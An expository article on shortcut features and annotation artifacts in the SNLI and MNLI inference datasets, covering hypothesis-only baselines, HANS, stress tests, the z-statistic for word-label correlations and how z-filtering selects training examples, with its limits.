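# Filtering biased examples out of training data, and its effect on out-of-distribution generalisation

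## Shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI, and the tests that expose them

A text classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new text. Sometimes a surface feature, such as a single word or the length of a sentence, happens to correlate with one label in the training examples, and the classifier learns to rely on that feature instead of learning the task. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and it works only on text that resembles the training text. One remedy is to filter the training data, deleting the examples that lead to the shortcut. Researchers have studied how much this helps performance on unfamiliar text and how much it hurts on familiar text, largely using one task, natural language inference, and two datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

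Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is contradiction. All four sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to the people who wrote their dataset.

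### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

That dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), takes nearly all its premises from an existing collection of photo captions. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The three labels are therefore nearly equally common, and every hypothesis was written with a particular label in mind. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, split into 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Further annotators relabelled about a tenth of the pairs. Removing the few on which they reached no majority leaves about 549,000 training pairs.

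Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on a wider range of English. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, takes its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone calls and travel guides. Only five of the ten appear in the training set. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Williams and colleagues count 392,702 training pairs. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, list 382,702, possibly because they held 10,000 back. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used the SNLI and MNLI development sets to evaluate large language models.

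The procedure is efficient, but it encourages annotators to reuse the same tricks. For example, they can quickly make a false caption about people doing something by writing that nobody is doing it, or that the people are asleep. MNLI's 387 annotators wrote over a thousand hypotheses each on average, so they had many chances to repeat a trick.

### Clues in the hypothesis alone

Two groups measured these shortcuts in 2018 using a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that receives the hypothesis but never the premise. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, such a model should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is correct for 34% to 35% of the test pairs. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and pairs of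 adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, 53.9% of matched MNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses and reached 69.0% on SNLI. MNLI's test labels are not public, so they used its development sets, reaching 55.5% on matched and 55.2% on mismatched.

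What gives the labels away is easy to find. For each word *w* and label *l*, Poliak and colleagues computed the share of the hypotheses containing the word that carry the label:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

In their SNLI counts, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" are in contradictions, as are 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". All five occurrences of "Opposing" are in entailments, but so few occurrences are much weaker evidence. The z-statistic, a later measure, corrects for this. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often contain generic words such as "animal" and "instrument", while neutral ones often add adjectives, causes and purposes. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, with a median of 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. The researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts, and suspect that the instructions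 to annotators encouraged some of them. The instructions' example of an entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and their example of a neutral hypothesis ends in a purpose clause.

*HypoNLI* (2020) likewise traces the bias to workers writing hypotheses for a specified label. Poliak and colleagues' comparison of ten datasets mostly fits this account. On three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. But on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label. Part of that gain came from facts about the world that hold whatever the premise, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

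A hypothesis-only score proves that the hypothesis contains a clue to the label, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. To test for this reliance, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset of the remaining pairs. The hard subsets, SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard, hold about a third of the SNLI test set and a little under half of each MNLI test set. The best of three retrained full models got 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it got 87.6% and 64.1%. Reliance on artifacts would produce this gap, but if the hard subset collects pairs with unusual wording or doubtful labels, that would also produce some of it. The split cannot separate the two causes.

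### Word overlap, and the HANS test set

Some clues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only model cannot detect them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied the most important of these, the lexical-overlap heuristic of assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

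MNLI contains little evidence against the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 are weaker evidence because they have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation.

They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had adopted the rule. It covers lexical overlap and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence heuristic is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and the constituent heuristic is that it entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. For each heuristic they wrote ten sentence templates, five for pairs on which the heuristic is right and five for pairs on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs. The pairs use a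 small vocabulary, with nouns such as "judge", "doctor" and "actor" and verbs that appear in MNLI often enough for a model to have learned them.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. If a model was trained on three labels, its neutral and contradiction predictions both count as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, compared with about 33% on ordinary three-label NLI.

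The heuristics are right on every entailment pair in HANS and wrong on every non-entailment pair, so the two halves need separate scores. BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art, got 84% on the MNLI test set. On the entailment half of HANS it scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the heuristic, and on the non-entailment half it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. BERT predicted entailment for nearly every pair, so the average of the six scores is only about 55%. Always predicting entailment would score exactly 50%, the same as random guessing would on average. A ten-point rise in the overall score is therefore ambiguous. The model may have learned something about word order, or it may just answer "non-entailment" more often and lose some accuracy on the entailment half.

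People can label most HANS examples correctly, with crowd workers scoring 76% on a sample and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on the two halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes do not follow the heuristics. Overall HANS scores also vary between training runs. Wu and colleagues report an average of 54.4% over five runs of BERT on the same MNLI data, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a small difference between two single runs means little.

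### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data collected in the same way as the original, unfiltered training set, such as the ordinary SNLI and MNLI test sets. The mismatched MNLI set uses different genres, but the same kind of worker wrote its hypotheses under nearly the same instructions. The shortcuts therefore still work on it, and the hypothesis-only score barely drops.

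Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from another source, or on data in which features and labels are related differently. SNLI-hard meets only the second condition. It consists of ordinary SNLI pairs, about the same kinds of photos, that a fastText classifier got wrong. Selecting them this way broke the usual link between features and labels, and fastText scores zero on them by construction. HANS meets both conditions, because it changes that link and its sentences come from templates that produce text unlike anything workers wrote for MNLI. A method can improve accuracy on one of these test sets and have no effect on the other, so a claim of "better OOD generalisation" is too vague unless it names the test set.

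### Stress tests, diagnostics and adversarial examples

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from mistakes. They read 100 pairs from the matched development set of MNLI that the best sentence-encoding model of the time had got wrong, and sorted them by apparent cause; word overlap accounted for 29 and negation for 13. They then built six tests:

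- Word overlap: add "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis.
- Negation: add "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis.
- Length mismatch: add "and true is true" five times to the end of every premise.
- Antonymy: replace a word in a sentence by its opposite, which should give a contradiction.
- Numerical reasoning: change or qualify the numbers in sentences from algebra problems.
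- Spelling errors: corrupt one word in the hypothesis, by swapping neighbouring letters or, as *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes, by hitting a neighbouring key.

The first three tests join a statement that is always true to one of the two sentences. This doesn't change the relation between the sentences, so the original label still holds. The accuracy of the model whose errors inspired the tests fell from 74.2% on matched MNLI to 39.5% when the added statement contained a negation. Chance is 33%. The other five models' accuracy also fell, but by less.

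These tests measure less than their names suggest. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise. Some models may also fail only because they haven't seen similar examples in training. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) trained models further on a small number of examples from each test. For word overlap and negation, this closed the gap between accuracy on the test and accuracy on the original data. It brought no significant improvement for spelling errors and length mismatch, and for numerical reasoning it closed the gap but reduced accuracy on the original data. Low scores on the word overlap and negation tests may therefore reflect gaps in the training set more than limits on what the model can learn.

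NLI Diagnostics is a set of roughly 1,100 pairs that experts compiled by hand for GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. It groups the pairs by the kind of knowledge they require (word meaning, sentence structure, logic, or facts about the world) rather than targeting a single shortcut.

For Adversarial NLI, annotators wrote hypotheses to make a trained model answer wrongly, over three rounds with stronger models each time. The hypothesis alone still helps somewhat in predicting the label. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 43.3% on the second round and 43.0% on the third after training on this data alone, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. Trained on the same data, the full model reached about 86% on MNLI, so the low scores are due more to difficult test pairs than to bad training data. Scores this close to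 the hypothesis-only level also make it hard to detect the effect of a training method.

The last test is a collection. Liu and colleagues assembled it in 2020 after finding that debiasing methods tend to fix one known bias and leave others in place. Wu and colleagues describe its seven parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| PI-CD | Pairs selected with a hypothesis-only classifier, after Gururangan and colleagues |
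| PI-SP | Pairs from *HypoNLI* that target surface patterns in the hypothesis |
| IS-SD | HANS |
| IS-CS | Pairs whose individual words point to the wrong label |
| LI-LI | Pairs that turn on word meaning, partly from Naik and colleagues |
| LI-TS | Pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped |
| ST | The word-overlap, negation, length-mismatch and spelling stress tests |

The suite overlaps with the other tests, so a gain on its average does not add independent evidence to gains on MNLI-hard and HANS. The average also combines parts that differ greatly in difficulty. BERT trained on ordinary MNLI scores 53.5% on the HANS part and 85.5% on LI-LI.

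### Changing the data and leaving the model alone

If the training data causes a failure, changing the data should fix it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 newly generated HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained the same models. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). The fix was partly specific to the templates. When the researchers left out the pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, but kept the passive pairs labelled non-entailment, BERT got none of the omitted kind right. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

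Filtering also changes only the data, but it does so by removing examples. The model's architecture stays the same, as does the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Methods such as product of experts instead train the main model jointly with a deliberately biased one, so that the main model learns mostly from what the biased one gets wrong. Among filters, Z-filtering rejects examples with features that a statistical test ties to their label, while AFLite removes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably. Gururangan and colleagues had already considered training on hard examples alone, but doubted that it would be so simple, because removing examples in which a word is a clue to one label can make the same word a clue to another.

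## The z-statistic: measuring how far a feature gives away the label

Deleting the examples that teach a shortcut requires a way to decide which features give away a label. The share of a word's occurrences that carry one label is a poor guide alone when the word is rare. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that also accounts for the number of occurrences. The test uses standard statistics but relies on a more contentious assumption about what a language task ought to look like.

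### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. If there are two equally common labels, a text containing any given word is equally likely to have either one. With the three labels of NLI, each has a probability of one third. Only combinations of features determine the label. A "feature" here is usually a word, though Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

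Gardner and colleagues argue that people understand a sentence by combining many pieces of meaning, and that each piece alone reveals little about the whole. "Amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent speaker wouldn't judge a film review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned only how often reviewers use the word. The assumption is easy to accept for NLI, because the presence of "cat" in a hypothesis should not indicate whether the premise entails it. Gardner and colleagues extend it to language understanding in general. They also hold that data that fits this assumption is necessary to evaluate systems "and (presumably) to train them". The case for filtering training data depends on that presumption about training.

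### How a writer's habit becomes a correlation

Real datasets violate the assumption because people produce them. To model this, Gardner and colleagues imagine someone collecting examples from an unbiased source and throwing some of them away. Take film reviews with two labels, and suppose that exactly half of the source's reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever the collector draws a negative review containing the word, they reject it with probability *r* and draw again. The calculation then runs as follows:

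1. Let *f* be the share of drawn reviews that contain "amazing". Half of these are positive, and the collector keeps them all, which gives *f*/2.
2. The other half are negative, and the collector keeps a fraction 1 − *r* of them, which gives *f*(1 − *r*)/2.
3. Among the kept reviews containing "amazing", the positive share is therefore *f*/2 divided by *f*/2 + *f*(1 − *r*)/2.

The *f* cancels, and what remains is

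p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − *r*)

Without rejection, the share is one half. If the collector rejects half of the unwanted reviews, the share is two thirds, and it approaches 1 as *r* does. With three labels and an equal rejection rate for the two unwanted ones, the same steps give 1/(3 − 2*r*). The model roughly describes the result of crowd workers' habits and is not a claim that they actually write and discard sentences this way.

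Collecting more data in the same way reduces random variation but does not reduce the skew. Among *n* occurrences of the word, the observed positive share varies around 1/(2 − *r*), with variance p(1 − p)/*n* = (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*). (The published paper squares the fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)² once more. This appears to be a slip, since at *r* = 0 it would give 1/(16*n*), while the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4*n*). The test does not use that formula.) If *r* is 0.1, the true share is 52.6%, a skew of 2.6 points. At 100 occurrences, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 5 points, too large for the skew to be detected. At 10,000 occurrences it is half a point, and the skew is more than five times as large. More words therefore show a detectable correlation as a dataset grows, even though the writers have not become more biased.

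Recruiting more annotators can help because one person's verbal habits may cancel out another's, but it doesn't correct for habits they share, such as any that SNLI's instructions encouraged.

### The test

For a word that occurs *n* times, let p̂ be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for NLI. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*)

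The denominator is the standard error, so z is the number of standard errors by which the label's share exceeds a third. On the counts that Poliak and colleagues published, "Opposing" (5 occurrences) has a z of only 3.2, against 10.2 for "Nobody" (52), though each word always appears with a single label. "Sleeping" has a z of about 12 despite its lower share, because it occurs 108 times.

Gururangan and colleagues had instead ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a given word and label this equals log(p̂/p(label)). SNLI's labels are almost equally common, so ranking by PMI amounts to ranking by p̂ and takes no account of *n*. Three invented words show the difference:

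| Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI (natural logarithm) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 900 | 50% | 0.41 | 10.6 |
| 90,000 | 35% | 0.05 | 10.6 |

For the word with 900 occurrences, the standard error is 0.471/30, or 0.0157, and the excess over a third is 0.1667. For the word with 90,000, both numbers are ten times smaller, so z is the same. PMI ranks the word that occurs once at the top. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts, which pushes rare words down the ranking, but the choice of 100 has no theoretical justification.

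A high z is evidence that a correlation exists, but it is a poor measure of how much the correlation helps a guesser. Seeing the word with 90,000 occurrences raises the chance of guessing the label correctly from 33.3% to only 35%. But that small excess amounts to 1,500 surplus examples in the training set, against 150 for the word with 900 occurrences, and a model learns from all of them.

### What the test finds in SNLI

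Gardner and colleagues computed z for every word in SNLI, about 28,000 in total. At their chosen significance level of 0.01, chance alone would flag about 280 uncorrelated words. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and raises the critical z to about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as correlated with a label if 57% of its occurrences have that label, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

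Far more words pass the test than a ranking by PMI would suggest, including some quite ordinary ones. "For" and "to" have the highest values for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. The high values for "for" and "to" fit the purpose clauses that Gururangan and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues counted words in premises and hypotheses separately, because nearly every SNLI premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so premise words are almost uncorrelated with the label. They give z-values of 102.2 for "outside" in entailed hypotheses, and of 92.9 for "sleeping", 68.4 for "nobody" and 62.7 for "no" in contradictions. The test also works for features other than words. High overlap, where a hypothesis shares more than 80% of its words with the premise, has a z-value of 123.3 for entailment, higher than that of any single word.

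*No More Distractions* (2024) repeated the calculation and got roughly the same plot. But it first removed very common function words, so it probably can't confirm the results for the words "for" and "to". The formula treats occurrences as independent, but Gardner and colleagues counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example, where both occurrences have the same label. One worker's habit can also recur in hundreds of hypotheses. The true standard errors are therefore somewhat larger than the formula's, which hardly matters at a z of 60 or 100 but is a reason to distrust words that only just pass.

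Later papers applied the test to other datasets. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) used it on statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. Only about 22% were plausible, and a p₀ of one half would have made nearly every word look like a clue to "implausible", so the paper set p₀ to each label's actual share. It also ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese inference dataset generated from templates, used the test during construction to guide changes to words and templates until few correlations remained. *WANLI* (2022), an NLI dataset made with the help of the language model GPT-3, still has words that correlate with labels, so replacing human writers with a model does not remove the problem. Apart from "not" and "no", these words tend to differ from MNLI's, and they include unlikely clues such as "second" and "was".

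### Whether models pick up the correlations

A correlation in the data does no harm if models ignore it. To check whether they do, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. They entered each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the probability that the model gave to a label. They assigned every word with at least 20 occurrences to the label for which its z was largest. Then, for each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest.

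The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction, relative to the low-z words. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, which would fit their theory, but they used a different model (RoBERTa) for RTE, which could also explain the smaller difference.

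The SNLI result shows that the model has learned the correlations, but it is less clear whether the model uses them on whole sentences. One-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and without other information the model may well rely on word frequencies that it would not use in context. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose such unnatural inputs because swapping high-z words for low-z words in real sentences would have produced nonsense.

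### The same test on filtered and edited data

Gardner and colleagues also ran the test on a subset of SNLI selected by another group's method, Dataset Cartography, which sorts examples by how a model's predictions on them behave during training. The subset consisted of examples the method labels "ambiguous", and earlier work had found that models trained on such examples generalise better. Gardner and colleagues balanced the subset's labels and compared it with a random sample of SNLI of the same size, 24% of the data. The sizes had to match because each word occurs less often in a smaller sample, so fewer words pass the test. The ambiguous examples had far fewer correlated words than the random sample, with reductions in both mild and extreme correlations. Dataset Cartography doesn't select examples directly by their words, so this result suggests that the features the z-statistic detects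 have a good deal to do with what makes an example easy for a model.

Yet they call filtering "somewhat unsatisfying" because it removes a whole example on account of one feature. For a word like "nobody", whose *r* is close to 1, deleting the biased examples could remove almost every use of the word from the dataset. A model trained on the remainder would have few chances to learn what it means.

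The alternative is to edit examples and label them again. Suppose a share *p* of the examples containing a word have the positive label, and editors keep the word but change other things, so that the label flips with probability *s*. The new share is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*. If *s* is one half, the new share is one half whatever *p* was. If the label always flips, the skew reverses. It is therefore best to flip the label in about half of the edits. Editors of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, came close to that rate, and the label shares for nearly all words in their edited questions were within the range expected by chance. Editors of IMDb film reviews flipped practically every label, and the edited reviews looked as skewed as the originals, presumably because the editors swapped the telltale words along with the label. The calculation assumes that the decision to flip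 doesn't depend on the word, which will rarely be true of real editors.

### When the correlation is legitimate

If every word that correlates with a label counts as an artifact, the z-statistic will flag words like "amazing", which really is evidence that a reviewer liked a film. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) develops this objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would hardly use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The z-statistic does not distinguish these two cases, because it only measures how often words and labels occur together. Separating them requires knowing what would happen to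 the label if the word changed.

Eisenstein makes the point precise with a toy language whose sentences consist of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose 90% of both positive and negative sentences have a verb that isn't negated. Then 90% of positive sentences contain a positive adjective, and so do 10% of negative ones ("the pizza wasn't delicious"). If the two sentiments are equally common, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time, even though no writer has shown any bias. The verb and the adjective would each give no information about the sentiment only if half of all sentences contained a negation, which doesn't happen in natural text. Even then, changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment, so a z of zero does not prove that a word is irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to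 be spurious in the causal sense, and that deciding whether a correlated feature is spurious requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to NLI. Some features are irrelevant, like a director's name in a review. Others are necessary but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about growth only because of its "not". They trained RoBERTa on MNLI examples grouped by a feature, with the labels balanced within each group so that the feature no longer predicted the label. When the feature was irrelevant (two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis), a model trained on one group did about as well on the other. When it was word overlap, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, particularly on entailments. Performance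 still depended on overlap after the correlation was removed because the two groups require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only knowledge of word meaning, while inferring that a place is cold because it is in northern Canada requires some knowledge of geography.

Gardner and colleagues partly answer this objection themselves. They accept that "amazing" predicts positive reviews, and that anyone who only wants to classify reviews accurately should use it. But they call it a red herring when the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. They also make an exception to their own rule in an analysis of sentence parsing, where they don't count a near-perfect correlation as an artifact because the grammar of "have" and "of" almost determines the answer. One can add that how often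 people negate a positive adjective varies between sources of text, as Eisenstein grants, so a model that relies on negation being rare will fail where it is common.

The reply is strongest for NLI. A hypothesis has no label without a premise, so there is much less reason to treat a single word in it as evidence of the label than there is for "amazing" in a review. Negation bears on whether two sentences conflict, but its strong link with contradiction in SNLI and MNLI comes from the way workers wrote the hypotheses. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the link as present in crowdsourced data and absent from text produced under more natural conditions. So a large z in these two datasets is good evidence of a habit worth correcting, provided the correction leaves the model the examples it needs to learn what "not" does. Wu and colleagues chose by hand the kinds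 of feature their filter tests, because they considered these unrelated to the task. But one of those kinds is every word and every pair of adjacent words, so the filter treats "not" like any other word.

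## How z-filtering selects and rejects examples

Wu and colleagues' procedure, z-filtering, builds a new dataset one batch at a time and measures the correlations in the examples kept so far. This avoids a problem with the simplest method, which is to compute each feature's z-statistic once, on the full dataset, and delete every example in which a top-ranked feature appears with the label it predicts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "sleeping", for example, would turn the word into a clue against contradiction, a risk that Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out.

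### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty set of kept examples.
2. Compute z on the kept set for every feature and every label.
3. For each label, list the *k* features with the highest z. Wu and colleagues set *k* to 20.
4. Take the next batch. Reject each example that contains a feature on the list for its own label, and keep the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no examples are left.

Z-filtering accepts the whole first batch because there are no statistics yet. After that, it rejects any example that contains even one listed feature. An example with a 14-word premise and an 8-word hypothesis contains up to 42 single words and pairs of adjacent words, and any one of them can exclude it.

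Each list applies to only one label. If "sleeping" is on the contradiction list, a neutral pair containing the word can still enter the filtered dataset, unless it also contains something on the neutral list. The correlation between the word and contradiction shrinks because the number of contradictions containing it stays fixed while the counts for the other two labels rise.

The lists have a fixed length and no minimum z, so the filter blocks exactly 20 features per label, even if some are listed by chance or hundreds of others are significant.

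### An example worked by hand

Suppose the kept set contains 60 pairs with "sleeping" in the hypothesis, and 40 of them are contradictions. The share of contradictions is 0.667, which is 0.333 above one third. The standard error is 0.471/√60, or 0.061, so z is about 5.5. If this puts the word on the contradiction list, the filter now rejects new contradictions containing "sleeping" and accepts pairs containing it that have other labels. After it accepts 20 such pairs, 40 of 80 are contradictions. The excess is then 0.167, the standard error is 0.053, and z is about 3.2. After another 40, the share would be exactly one third and z would be zero.

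In practice the process usually stops before the correlation reaches zero. Say the 20th-highest z for contradiction is 4.0. "Sleeping" falls to that value after 12 new pairs, when 40 of its 72 pairs are contradictions, and one more takes it off the list. At the next update, contradictions with the word can enter again, and a single one (41 of 74) brings z back above 4.0. After that the word goes on and off the list, and its z stays near the cut-off. The filter therefore holds the strongest correlations down to about the level of the 20th.

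That level rises as the kept set grows. An unlisted word occurs more often but keeps roughly the same label share, and with a constant share, z doubles whenever the number of occurrences quadruples. Eventually, a common word with a mild skew has a higher z than a listed word.

### The features

Wu and colleagues test six kinds of feature:

- **Single words and pairs of adjacent words**, counted separately in premise and hypothesis. These cover clues such as "nobody" and "is sleeping".
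- **Hypothesis length**, because entailed hypotheses tend to be short and neutral ones long.
- **Length ratio**, the length of the hypothesis divided by that of the premise. This can catch entailments that a worker made by shortening the caption.
- **Lexical overlap**, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. It targets the heuristic that HANS was built to expose.
- **A hypothesis-only model's prediction.** The model is a BERT classifier trained on the original dataset, and its guess can reflect clues that are spread over several words.
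- **The null feature**, a dummy that every example has.

Numerical features enter as yes-or-no conditions, such as an overlap above 0.8 or a hypothesis of fewer than five words.

The null feature keeps the three labels balanced. Every example has this feature, so the share of its examples with a given label is that label's share of the kept set. If contradictions become too common, the null feature's z for contradiction rises. Once the feature is on the list, the filter rejects every new contradiction, whatever words it contains, until enough examples with the other labels have been added.

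The hypothesis-only prediction is the strongest feature in SNLI, with a z of 422.1 for entailment, 436.1 for neutral and 433.9 for contradiction. The highest z for any other feature is 123.3. If the model predicts each label about equally often, these values correspond to about 80% accuracy. That is well above the 67% to 69% that earlier hypothesis-only models reached on SNLI's test set, probably because BERT is a stronger model and was predicting labels for pairs it had been trained on.

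This one feature can explain most of what the filter deletes. To bring the share of correct guesses down to about a third, the filter can keep only one correctly guessed pair for every two wrongly guessed ones. About 106,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs would be wrongly guessed, so the filter could keep roughly 160,000 in total. Wu and colleagues used all the features and kept 127,000.

### Starting from a seed dataset

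A second version, conditional z-filtering, starts with an existing dataset, the seed. It keeps every seed example and adds new ones to offset the seed's correlations. The filter admits only new examples that lack the features that predict their label in the seed and in the examples added so far.

Diluting a correlation this way takes many new examples. In SNLI, "sleeping" has a z of 92.9 for contradiction. If 88% of its occurrences are in contradictions, as Poliak and colleagues counted, the word must occur about 6,400 times. Bringing z down to 17 would then take about 7,700 new pairs that contain "sleeping" and have another label. Such pairs are scarce if their source has the same biases as the seed data. When Wu and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI and had it write new pairs, ordinary z-filtering rejected about 85% of them, compared with 77% of SNLI itself.

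### How far the z-statistics fall

Wu and colleagues' final debiased version of SNLI combines filtered original pairs with filtered generated ones, for a total of 927,906 pairs. In this version, the highest z-value falls from 422.1 to 17.5 for entailment, from 436.1 to 15.3 for neutral and from 433.9 to 17.0 for contradiction. The five highest values for each label are now within 0.1 of one another, as expected if the filter holds many features at the same cut-off.

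Those five include some familiar clues. Complete overlap and hypotheses of fewer than five words are still associated with entailment, and "nothing" and "is no" with contradiction. Others are odd, such as "championship" and "green suit" for neutral and "york yankees" for contradiction.

A z of 17 is much lower than 422, but it is still far above what chance would produce. The significance threshold that Gardner and colleagues used for single words was about 5, and even a million tests, to allow for word pairs and other features, would raise it only to about 5.6. How much skew a given z allows depends on how often the feature occurs:

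| Occurrences | Highest label share at z = 5 | Highest label share at z = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 53% | 100% |
| 400 | 45% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 36% |

A word that occurs 144 times can therefore have the same label every time and still have a z below 17. The filter is much stricter with common features. The hypothesis-only model predicts contradiction for perhaps 300,000 pairs in the final set, and at a z of 16.9 only about 35% of those predictions are correct, barely better than chance. Even so, at a z of 17, the word with 10,000 occurrences has about 800 more examples with its most common label than chance would produce, compared with 96 for the word with 144.

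### Where the method breaks down

The filter can only remove correlations with features that someone has thought to test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, object more generally that refining datasets relies on people analysing the data by hand and may miss biased features. Their method needs no predefined list of these features. It trains a generator to write examples with fewer of them and adds these examples to a growing pool of data. They report that it did significantly better than earlier ways of refining datasets on two language-understanding tasks.

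Z-filtering partly answers the objection, because the hypothesis-only model can detect clues in the hypothesis that nobody has named. It has no equivalent model for clues in the relation between the two sentences. The only features that compare the sentences are overlap and length ratio, and both ignore word order. The filter therefore cannot distinguish a hypothesis that copies an unbroken run of words from the premise, the pattern behind one of the HANS heuristics, from one that uses the same words in a different order.

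The filtered set also depends on the order of the data, because the filter passes through the examples once and its decisions are final. A contradiction containing "sleeping" is kept if it arrives while the word is off the list, but an equally good one in the next batch may be rejected. Early decisions are especially arbitrary because they rest on so few examples. In a kept set of 200 pairs, a word that happens to occur three times with the same label has a z of 2.4. That may be enough to put it on the list, and the filter will then reject good examples because of a coincidence.

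A more serious problem is that most of the rejected examples are probably labelled correctly. In SNLI, "nobody" has a z of 68.4 for contradiction. If the word appears only in contradictions, as in Poliak and colleagues' counts, that z implies about 2,340 occurrences. A z ceiling of 17 would leave about 144 of them. Z-filtering would therefore delete 94% of the word's occurrences, short of the complete removal that Gardner and colleagues feared.

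The filter also does not check whether labels are correct. If a worker mistakenly labels a contradiction containing "nobody" as neutral, the filter can keep the pair even though it would reject the same pair with the correct label. Filtering can therefore increase the proportion of wrong labels in the remaining data.

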